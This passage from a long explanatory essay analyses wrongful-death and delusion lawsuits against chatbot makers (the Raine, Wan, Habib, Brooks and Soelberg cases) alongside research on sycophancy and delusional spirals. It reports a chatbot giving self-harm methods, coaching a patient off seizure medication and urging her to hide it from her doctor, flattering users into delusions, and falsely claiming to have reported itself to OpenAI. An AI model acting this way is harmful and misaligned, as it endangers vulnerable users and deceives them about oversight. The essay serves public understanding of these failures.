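By the family's account, Adam said plainly in the last conversation what his preparations were for, and ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking. Disguise cannot explain exchanges like this, so OpenAI's argument depends on how many of the dangerous answers followed disguised requests rather than open ones. That could be counted from the full logs, but not from the excerpts, because the family's lawyers selected them.

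### Referrals and earlier suicidal thoughts

ChatGPT could have made the 100 referrals and also given the dangerous answers. The lawyers write that it sometimes gave crisis resources and then continued to discuss methods. If OpenAI's figure is close to 100, and each referral responded to a different flagged message, about a quarter of the 377 flagged messages got one. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to name crisis lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom, which anyone can contact directly. Naming a crisis line is a real safeguard, but it does little good if ChatGPT's next reply gives information that the safeguards should have withheld.

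The family's lawyers confirm part of what OpenAI says about Adam's history, quoting him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and nobody can know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have added to the existing danger. The attempts the family describes all happened in the last three weeks of his life, after ChatGPT had begun to discuss methods with him. This timing fits the claim that ChatGPT made things worse, but it would also fit a crisis that was deepening for other reasons and led to both the attempts and his questions about methods.

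OpenAI's point about ignored cries for help is similarly limited, because the people around Adam depended partly on him for what they knew, and in the excerpts ChatGPT advised him to say less.

### What is sealed, and where the case stands

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original lawsuit quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. In an update on 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of them sealed, and that the court would decide what to make public. The family apparently wants more of the transcripts to be public than OpenAI initially made available.

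In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among those before it. By August the cases were with Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By November 2026 the Raine case apparently had no trial date and no ruling on what caused Adam's death.

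### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's statement of August 2025 does not fit easily with its later emphasis on evasion. OpenAI wrote that there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". It said that safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI did not mention Adam, but its example closely resembles his family's account and is also consistent with the 100 referrals.

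The company did not explain why this happens. A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages may outweigh what it was trained to do at the first sign of danger. Whatever the cause, a user can make this happen without lying, just by continuing the conversation. The family says that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

The lawyers also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before release. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

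OpenAI's own statements therefore best support the label of malfunction. The company trained ChatGPT not to give self-harm instructions, and if the excerpts are accurate, ChatGPT gave them. Misalignment in the broad sense is also plausible, because OpenAI has conceded that GPT-4o leaned towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", or sycophantic. The Decoder reports that one of its developers called the model "insufficiently aligned". Both remarks are about GPT-4o in general, so they are weaker evidence of what went wrong in Adam's conversations. Neither side has much reason to argue for malfunction, because OpenAI would be admitting a fault in its product and the family wants to show that the company made a choice.

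### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before they answer. It announced this change in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, along with the parental controls, which can alert parents when a teenager may be in distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a person whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

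That month OpenAI also described "safety summaries", short notes meant to make ChatGPT more careful by carrying warning signs from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT's ordinary memory had stored Adam's age and his remark that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline", according to his family, but this did not make it more careful. OpenAI published results for these and earlier changes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

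| What OpenAI measured (suicide and self-harm) | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in real use that fell short of its standard, October 2025 | 65% fewer | GPT-5 as released on 15 August 2025 |
| Undesired answers in difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | 52% fewer | GPT-4o |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% met the standard | 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
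| Difficult long conversations | Over 95% "reliability" | No earlier figure stated |
| Safe answers in long single conversations, May 2026 | 50% improvement | Before the update |
| Safe answers when the warning signs were in earlier conversations, May 2026 | 39% improvement | Before the update |

OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests itself. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. Their ratings are the only comparison between a newer model and the one Adam used. OpenAI gives no starting level for the 2026 improvements, so readers cannot tell how often the updated model still fails. However, the company deliberately chose hard cases, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use.

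However, everyday use is very large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate stayed the same, that is over 1.3 million people a week, and even a small share of bad answers would reach many of them.

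Oregon's lawsuit cites a less favourable outside test, in which Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, assessed a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no resource of any kind 25% of the time, Freedom Bunker reports. OpenAI used different prompts and scoring, so the figures do not directly contradict each other.

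The improvements show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for people in Adam's position even if those people behaved the same way. They do not establish whether OpenAI could have made these changes by April 2025, or whether the changes would have saved him.

### Sewell Setzer: when the fiction is the product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, that year. She alleges that a chatbot playing a character from a television series drew him into a romantic relationship and stayed in character when he spoke of suicide. The company denied the allegations, PolitiFact reports.

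In the Raine case, OpenAI can say that a false claim about fiction got past a safeguard. Character.AI can hardly make that argument, because it offers role-play. Becoming attached to a companion chatbot is not misuse in any ordinary sense either, since people use them for companionship. The company could point out that it reminded users the characters were made up, but such a reminder does not help much if the danger to the user is real. A chatbot that is supposed to stay in character may also treat a real warning as part of the story.

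This is also harder to call a malfunction than Adam's case. If the developer wanted its characters to stay in role, the chatbot may have worked largely as intended, and the objection is to offering such a product to a 14-year-old. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead in 2025. Character.AI agreed in January 2026, according to AI Productivity, to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, but such settlements don't establish what caused a death.

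### Bowen Wan: no wish to die

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer at Amazon, had had epilepsy since she was 14. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day plan that took her off her seizure medication in about 25 days without a doctor's approval. They say it also told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. She died in February 2026, two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports these claims and mentions no allegation that she wanted to die.

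No one alleges a harmful purpose, so the case could count only as accidental misuse, and only if OpenAI did not intend people to rely on ChatGPT for medical treatment. OpenAI could cite its advice to check ChatGPT's answers, as it did against the Raines. But it has also said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and in January 2026 it launched a dedicated space for such questions, while stressing that this does not replace professional care. OpenAI will find it difficult to call Wan's questions improper after inviting people to ask about their health.

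The family's lawyers argue mainly from OpenAI's behaviour rules, which do not let users override the limit on reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers ask why medication did not get the same protection as copyright. One answer is that a ban on discussing medication would block many useful replies, including advice to call a doctor before stopping a drug. A ban on writing plans to come off a prescribed drug would be much narrower. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents also claim ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

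Wan's neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off the drug, so she probably could not have got such a plan from him. But she might have stopped without a plan, and this kind of death also happens to people who take their medication. A spokesman for OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model the company has since withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died. Removing the model prevents a repeat in the app but does not show whether the model did what the family says.

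### Mathias Habib: who brought up the subject?

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. Their complaint was one of 13 filed against the company in two days, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

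LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's fuller chronology. For nearly three years Mathias had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism, the book's philosophy, was a cult. Over the next three months, the family alleges, ChatGPT steered him towards Nietzsche and nihilism and reinforced dark ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. His parents say that it knew his age and alerted nobody in the 23 days that followed.

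Of all these accounts, this one is the hardest to describe as misuse. Asking about a classic book is an ordinary use of ChatGPT, and nobody has publicly alleged that Mathias disguised a request. OpenAI could say that the conversation of 30 March broke its ban on use for self-harm, but if the family is right, ChatGPT had already helped to bring him to that point. OpenAI could also ask whether he had a parent's consent, and whether his parents had set up the controls available by then. In its February update, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on such lawsuits in general, because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

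The claim that ChatGPT moved from the book to despair "unprompted" needs checking against the logs, because Mathias's questions may have led it there. He chose the first topic himself, and Marcus Aurelius writes a good deal about death, so a conversation about his book could reach the subject without anyone steering it there. According to the family, police found no family conflict or mental illness and named long, personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. That account of the findings is secondhand, and even a thorough investigation can miss a teenager's distress.

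OpenAI answered Wan's case by saying that it had since discontinued the model. It cannot give that answer in Mathias's case if he was using the ordinary consumer app, because he asked about ending his life more than six weeks after the company had removed GPT-4o from that app. This was also five months after OpenAI announced that its newer models handled such conversations better.

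## Who led whom in the reported delusional spirals?

The public record does not show whether Mathias Habib or ChatGPT turned their conversations towards death. Allan Brooks's case is much better documented. Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He recovered, and has let outsiders read his conversations with ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg's case is less well documented. He killed his mother and himself that August after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that people were persecuting him.

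### How a question about pi became a discovery

Brooks was 47 and had no psychiatric history, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He had used ChatGPT for years. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he used it for "random queries", such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes dated messages that show how the conversation developed.

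| Date in 2025 | What Brooks did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Asked about pi, then suggested that numbers might change over time | Told him, within 36 messages, that he had "pierced the veil" |
| 6–8 May | Objected that he had not finished high school, but tried out the theory on his laptop | Compared him with Leonardo da Vinci, proposed a test on a well-known puzzle and said the work was worth patenting |
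| 8 May | Asked what else the theory could do | Suggested cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and bank transactions |
| By 15 May | Wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others | Claimed that the two of them had broken modern encryption, told him to warn the authorities and prepared the documents |
| 17 May | Worried about having revealed the theory | Told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable" |
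| 18 May | Asked whether it was self-aware | Said not in the human sense, then called itself close to sentient |
| Late May | Contacted astronomers about a message from aliens | Had suggested applying the theory to radio signals from space, and claimed to have decoded one |
| 24 May | Described the theory in neutral terms to Gemini, Google's chatbot | Defended the theory, then admitted that it was false |

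Brooks supplied the original idea, idle speculation about whether numbers change over time, but ChatGPT was the first to call it a breakthrough. It also proposed most of the later steps, named the theory "chronoarithmics" and kept asking whether he wanted to write it up. In the usual pattern Stanford HAI describes, the person also presents an unusual idea first, and the model then affirms it or helps to build on it. ChatGPT went further with Brooks by telling him he had broken the world's encryption before he had claimed this himself, which made a flattering hobby frightening.

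Brooks helped drive the conversation too. He told ChatGPT he had always felt destined for something greater, paid for a subscription to continue the work, and eventually spent more than ten hours a day on it. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has criticised the industry since leaving, read Brooks's whole exchange with ChatGPT. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Adler also ran automatic classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, they found unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and flattery of Brooks as unique in 91%. These figures measure how much ChatGPT agreed with Brooks, but they are little evidence of which of them took the idea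 further. They are also hard to interpret without scores for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot helping with a recipe presumably also agrees most of the time.

The classifiers matter more as evidence about OpenAI, which had developed them in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Futurism notes that the company has not said whether it uses them. According to Adler, their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. If so, OpenAI could have detected the problem as it happened, without Brooks having to act differently.

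### How ChatGPT answered his doubts

Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and Jutla and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. On the first night he asked if he sounded delusional, and it answered "Not even remotely crazy". On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. He was nearly right, but ChatGPT told him that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating. When he wrote that he had lost his mind and needed human help, it complimented him.

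Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected he had mania with delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT replied with a list of reasons why he was not having delusions, and added that he did not need his brother to believe him.

ChatGPT's reassurances to Brooks matter more than its early praise in deciding who caused the harm. In the espionage case, Anthropic could argue that Claude lacked the context to see what the attackers were doing. But Brooks gave ChatGPT the correct explanation several times, in plain words, and passed on a relative's warning, so missing information doesn't explain why it reassured him anyway.

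Gemini also failed at first. When Brooks described his theory to it in mid-May, it replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius of a kind almost unprecedented in history. The answer was conditional, but it did nothing to temper his belief. On 24 May, after the experts he had contacted about aliens had not replied, he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. This time it put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". He spent half an hour passing replies between the two chatbots until ChatGPT agreed with Gemini.

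Brooks concluded that his first questions to Gemini had been leading, and OpenAI could use this to argue that he had steered ChatGPT in the same way. But his question about the role-playing loop was not leading, or at least did not lead towards the answer he got. The neutral wording may have helped on 24 May. It may also have helped that Gemini was starting afresh, whereas ChatGPT was continuing a conversation that had been enthusiastic on both sides for weeks. Either way, Brooks devised the test that ended the episode.

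### The report that ChatGPT did not send

Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

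The false report is the clearest malfunction in the case. It came after the delusion had ended, so it cannot have caused the delusion, but it could easily have stopped a distressed user from looking for real help. Brooks also complained to OpenAI directly. One reply, apparently from a human support worker, acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". That comes close to admitting a malfunction, although a support worker does not speak for the company in court. Adler found that OpenAI's replies were largely generic or misdirected, with advice about personalisation settings, and saw no sign that anyone had passed the case to the safety team.

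ChatGPT also wrote long confessions, with titles such as "gaslighting log", which Brooks took with him when he looked for a lawyer. These are poor evidence, because ChatGPT may have been following his lead when it agreed that it had manipulated him, as it may have been earlier when it agreed that he was a genius. The original messages are better evidence of what happened.

### What to call the Brooks case

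Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". His lawyers, like the Raine family's, therefore label the case defective design. *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites both the system's use and its malfunction, meaning inaccurate, overly flattering and uncorrected responses. Misalignment in the broad sense is also plausible if training rewarded agreement. The conversation began about a week after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people too much.

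Misuse is a poor description of what Brooks did. He asked a question about mathematics and wanted no one harmed, and no one has publicly claimed that he broke a rule. He wrote to security agencies because he thought he was warning them. He also checked ChatGPT's answers with his friends, with outside experts and twice with a rival product, so the charge of accidental misuse, that he relied on those answers without checking them, fits poorly too.

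Brooks still contributed to what happened, for example by working through the night and dismissing his brother's advice. That is a reason to attribute part of the harm to him without calling his conduct misuse. Adler similarly attributes such cases to a mix of the product's design, the model's tendencies, the way some people use chatbots and the support companies provide. OpenAI called Brooks's experience heartbreaking and had not filed a defence by March 2026, when Milton's article appeared.

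### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry and lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he beat and strangled her and then killed himself (Fortune, 2025). That December her estate sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and Sam Altman. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) calls it the first lawsuit against an AI company to allege harm to a third party.

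The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. It allegedly told him that she was watching him and that delivery drivers, police officers and friends were working against him. In one exchange, it suggested that a blinking printer was tracking him and that his mother was probably protecting it, according to Gülen (2025), in *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*. The estate also says that he and ChatGPT declared their love for each other, and that ChatGPT told him he had awakened it into consciousness. Canadian Lawyer's *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft* adds that ChatGPT allegedly never recommended professional help.

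In this version, ChatGPT led Soelberg. But he must have told it about the printer, because it couldn't otherwise have known that a light was blinking. ChatGPT introduced the suspicion if he asked only why the light was blinking, but confirmed one he already had if he asked whether his mother was using the printer to spy on him. The reply would be dangerous in either case, but only in the first would it support the claim that ChatGPT turned him against her. The messages immediately before the reply would show which question he asked.

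OpenAI had responded to a group of similar lawsuits the month before. A spokesperson quoted by Hindustan Times said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support. If ChatGPT behaved as the estate alleges, it malfunctioned, doing roughly the opposite of what OpenAI says it intended. The estate instead blames OpenAI's design choices, calling ChatGPT a "defective product".

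### The missing conversations

Canadian Lawyer reports that Adams's estate does not have Soelberg's full chat history and that OpenAI has refused to release it. *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a Particle.news summary, says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. The estate therefore has to argue from what is already public, whereas in the Raine case both sides have the transcripts and disagree about how much the public should see.

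The conversations OpenAI is withholding could change how the case is classified. The public ones do not show Soelberg planning to kill his mother or himself, according to The Blaze. If the others showed him asking for help with the killing, the case would be partly misuse, and attention would shift to how ChatGPT answered. If they showed ChatGPT repeatedly advising him to see a doctor, they would contradict one of the estate's main allegations. There are good reasons to keep a dead man's conversations private, but OpenAI cannot reasonably complain that the estate's excerpts lack context, as it did about the excerpts in the Raines' lawsuit, while it withholds the rest of the conversations.

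On the public evidence, Soelberg killed his mother without misusing ChatGPT. He seems to have used it to discuss his fears, and nothing public shows that he used it to help kill her. He is responsible for her death because he killed her, whether or not he breached OpenAI's terms.

### What prior illness explains

One could also attribute the Soelberg case to mental illness alone. The estate's own claim that ChatGPT intensified his delusions suggests that he already had them. According to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a second lawsuit, apparently over the same deaths, also claims that GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions about brain implants and assassination plots.

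Neither claim requires ChatGPT to have made a healthy man ill. To judge how much it contributed, we would need to know what Soelberg would have done if it had doubted his theories, and his illness makes that harder to determine. A person with persecutory delusions can come to fear a relative without any chatbot, so he might have killed his mother anyway. But he might have trusted her for longer if ChatGPT had told him that a printer can blink because it is low on ink. Medical records and his earliest conversations with ChatGPT would help show how fixed his beliefs were before it began to endorse them.

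Alex Taylor's death shows how an illness and a chatbot can both contribute to harm. Taylor, 35, had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of psychosis with mood disturbances. In April 2025 he came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. He told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood", and Jutla and colleagues quote replies that urged him on in similar language. Later its safeguards took effect and it advised him to get help. Police shot him dead the same day when he ran at them with a knife. His diagnoses help explain his belief about OpenAI, but not why ChatGPT encouraged him when he threatened violence.

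A chatbot may also interfere with treatment. Joe Alary, from the Toronto area, believed that he and his chatbot were close to a grand theory of physics. He spent time in a psychiatric ward and left with a prescription for mood stabilisers. Milton reports that Alary refused to take them after the chatbot agreed with his doubts about them. Even if his illness came first, the chatbot may have helped prolong it.

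### Why clinicians object to "AI psychosis"

Newspapers often call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not an official medical term and hides the difference between Taylor's case and Brooks's. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. Taylor had a diagnosed psychotic illness. Brooks had a false belief and some paranoia, but no reported diagnosis of psychosis. Clinical delusions also tend to survive contrary evidence, whereas he gave up his belief within about an hour of getting a straight answer.

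The term also suggests that AI is the cause. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had seen a dozen patients hospitalized with psychosis linked to AI use. According to Zafar's *AI Psychosis*, he added that AI was not directly responsible but played a key part in the feedback loop that distorted their thinking. It is often unclear whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first, since someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because other people have stopped listening. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that it is far too early to add a diagnosis such as "Chatbot Induced Psychosis" to the official manuals, because there are very few systematic studies.

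The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says there is evidence of trouble even in people with no earlier psychological problems. He says it typically affects those who use chatbots for hours on end and go without company, sleep or even food. Brooks fits this description. He was also smoking cannabis to calm his nerves, with ChatGPT's encouragement. Lack of sleep and cannabis can each contribute to psychotic symptoms, so even in this well-documented case the conversation was probably not the only cause.

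Cases of AI psychosis are also hard to count because the term is loose. The essay *In Search Of AI Psychosis* puts the yearly rate at about 1 in 10,000 people under a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 under a strict one.

Some clinicians compare these cases to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* notes that such a delusion often ends only when the second person gets away from the first. Applying the comparison requires deciding whether the user or the chatbot is the first person. Soelberg looks more like the first, since ChatGPT adopted his fears and elaborated on them. Brooks looks more like the second, at least after ChatGPT told him that they had broken the world's encryption.

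### Mariah Hill and Garrett Works

Some lawyers use a stronger term than the newspapers do. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced lawsuits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who it says suffered "AI-induced psychosis" after ChatGPT manipulated them for several months. Both are recovering. By using the word "induced", the group asserts a causal link that clinicians say is not established. When the same group, then called Tech Justice Law Project (2025), filed Brooks's lawsuit and six others, it accused ChatGPT of "supercharging AI delusions". Showing that ChatGPT intensified a delusion requires different evidence from showing that it caused one.

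According to Tech Justice Law, Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative, reliable source of information. Hill may have raised the subject herself. If so, her case depends on whether ChatGPT claimed to put her in touch with the dead, played along with a belief she already held, or treated her wish as grief. Works's case is harder to describe as misuse, since people commonly use chatbots to find information. The lawyers did not say in their announcement whether a doctor had diagnosed Hill or Works, or whether either had been ill before.

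## How much of a delusional spiral comes from the model?

Showing that ChatGPT induced Hill's or Works's psychosis would require knowing what would have happened to the same person with a different chatbot, or with none. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have used indirect methods. Some have analysed the chat logs of people who became deluded, looking for patterns in who influenced whom. Others have sent the same delusional messages to several models and compared the replies. The comparisons are stronger evidence because only the model changes. They show large differences in how often models go along with a false belief, but they do not measure how often people become ill as a result.

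### Why training can reward agreement

OpenAI trains its chat models to favour highly rated responses, and the rating combines several "reward signals". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the behaviour rules and whether users like it. The model's later behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

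People tend to like agreement. If training gives their approval too much weight, a model can earn high ratings by telling them they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as responses that look better to the people judging them without being better.

Approval is a particularly poor guide when the user has a false belief. Someone who has just read that his theory is brilliant may well click the thumbs-up button. If he finds out weeks later that the theory is worthless, he is unlikely to change the rating.

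Researchers knew about sycophancy well before the current lawsuits. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that documented chatbots flattering users and agreeing too readily, or that proposed remedies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, which reported that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to help others and more dependent on it.

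In a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, cited in the same paper, a sycophantic chatbot produced delusional spirals even in "ideal Bayesians", imaginary users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. A simulation cannot establish that real conversations work in a similar way, but if they do, a user can end up deluded without reasoning badly.

### How earlier messages keep a belief going

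A chatbot bases its replies on the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Once it has called an idea a breakthrough, it becomes more likely to write a reply consistent with that claim than to withdraw it. The user may then repeat the claim, which adds it to the conversation again.

Moore, Mock and colleagues tested the effect of length by placing more of the original conversation before the same exchange. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies expressing closeness to the user by about 6. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages, compared with 30.0% with none.

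The effect of the extra 100 messages remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. The chatbot's repetition of its own claims therefore explains only part of the effect, and length itself seems to matter. The models endorsed more delusions in longer conversations, but they did not become measurably more sycophantic.

Stored memory may carry a belief from one conversation into the next, though there is less evidence for this step. OpenAI said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. DelusionEval did not test memory.

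Users can also carry a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another. The chatbot wrote the message and later claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior", but the user kept bringing the character back.

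### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. According to the company, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

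The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

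OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI had already relied too much on user approval in training the model, and it did so again when it launched the update because of the users' response. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

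By OpenAI's account, the sycophancy was a malfunction, because the company's behaviour rules explicitly discouraged it. It was also misalignment in the broad sense, because training had caused it. ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week, did not suddenly change their habits that Friday, so the change in its replies came from the model.

But OpenAI described only what ChatGPT wrote, not what its users came to believe. The update was also live for only a few days. Brooks's conversation about pi began after OpenAI had restored a version it considered more balanced, so the update cannot explain what ChatGPT told him.

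### What the chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

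Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The researchers say in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers counted reflective summaries as sycophancy. The chatbots restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, but a chatbot that does this may only be confirming that it has understood.

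Some patterns suggest that the chatbots followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

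The chatbots gave their worst replies when users were at risk of harming themselves or others. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The researchers report two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%. Users raised the subject each time, but the chatbots could have replied without encouraging self-harm or violence.

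The study lacks a control group. All 19 participants had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. To find out whether flattery contributed, they would need logs from people who were flattered just as much and stayed well. If such people are common, flattery alone does little, and something about the user or the length of use must matter too.

### Which messages influenced which

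*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, apparently the same group, to see whose messages predicted what came next. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Endorsements appeared in 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages. The higher chatbot rate is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echoed their users, but chatbot messages are also usually longer and so have more room for an endorsement.

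The researchers then built a statistical model with four pathways, since each side can influence itself and the other. Every message that endorses a delusion adds to a running total for its pathway, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion with each turn. For a user's next message, the calculation is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + (strength × total from the chatbot) + (strength × total from the user)

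The calculation for a chatbot's next message has the same form. Log-odds express probability in a way that lets influences be added together. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

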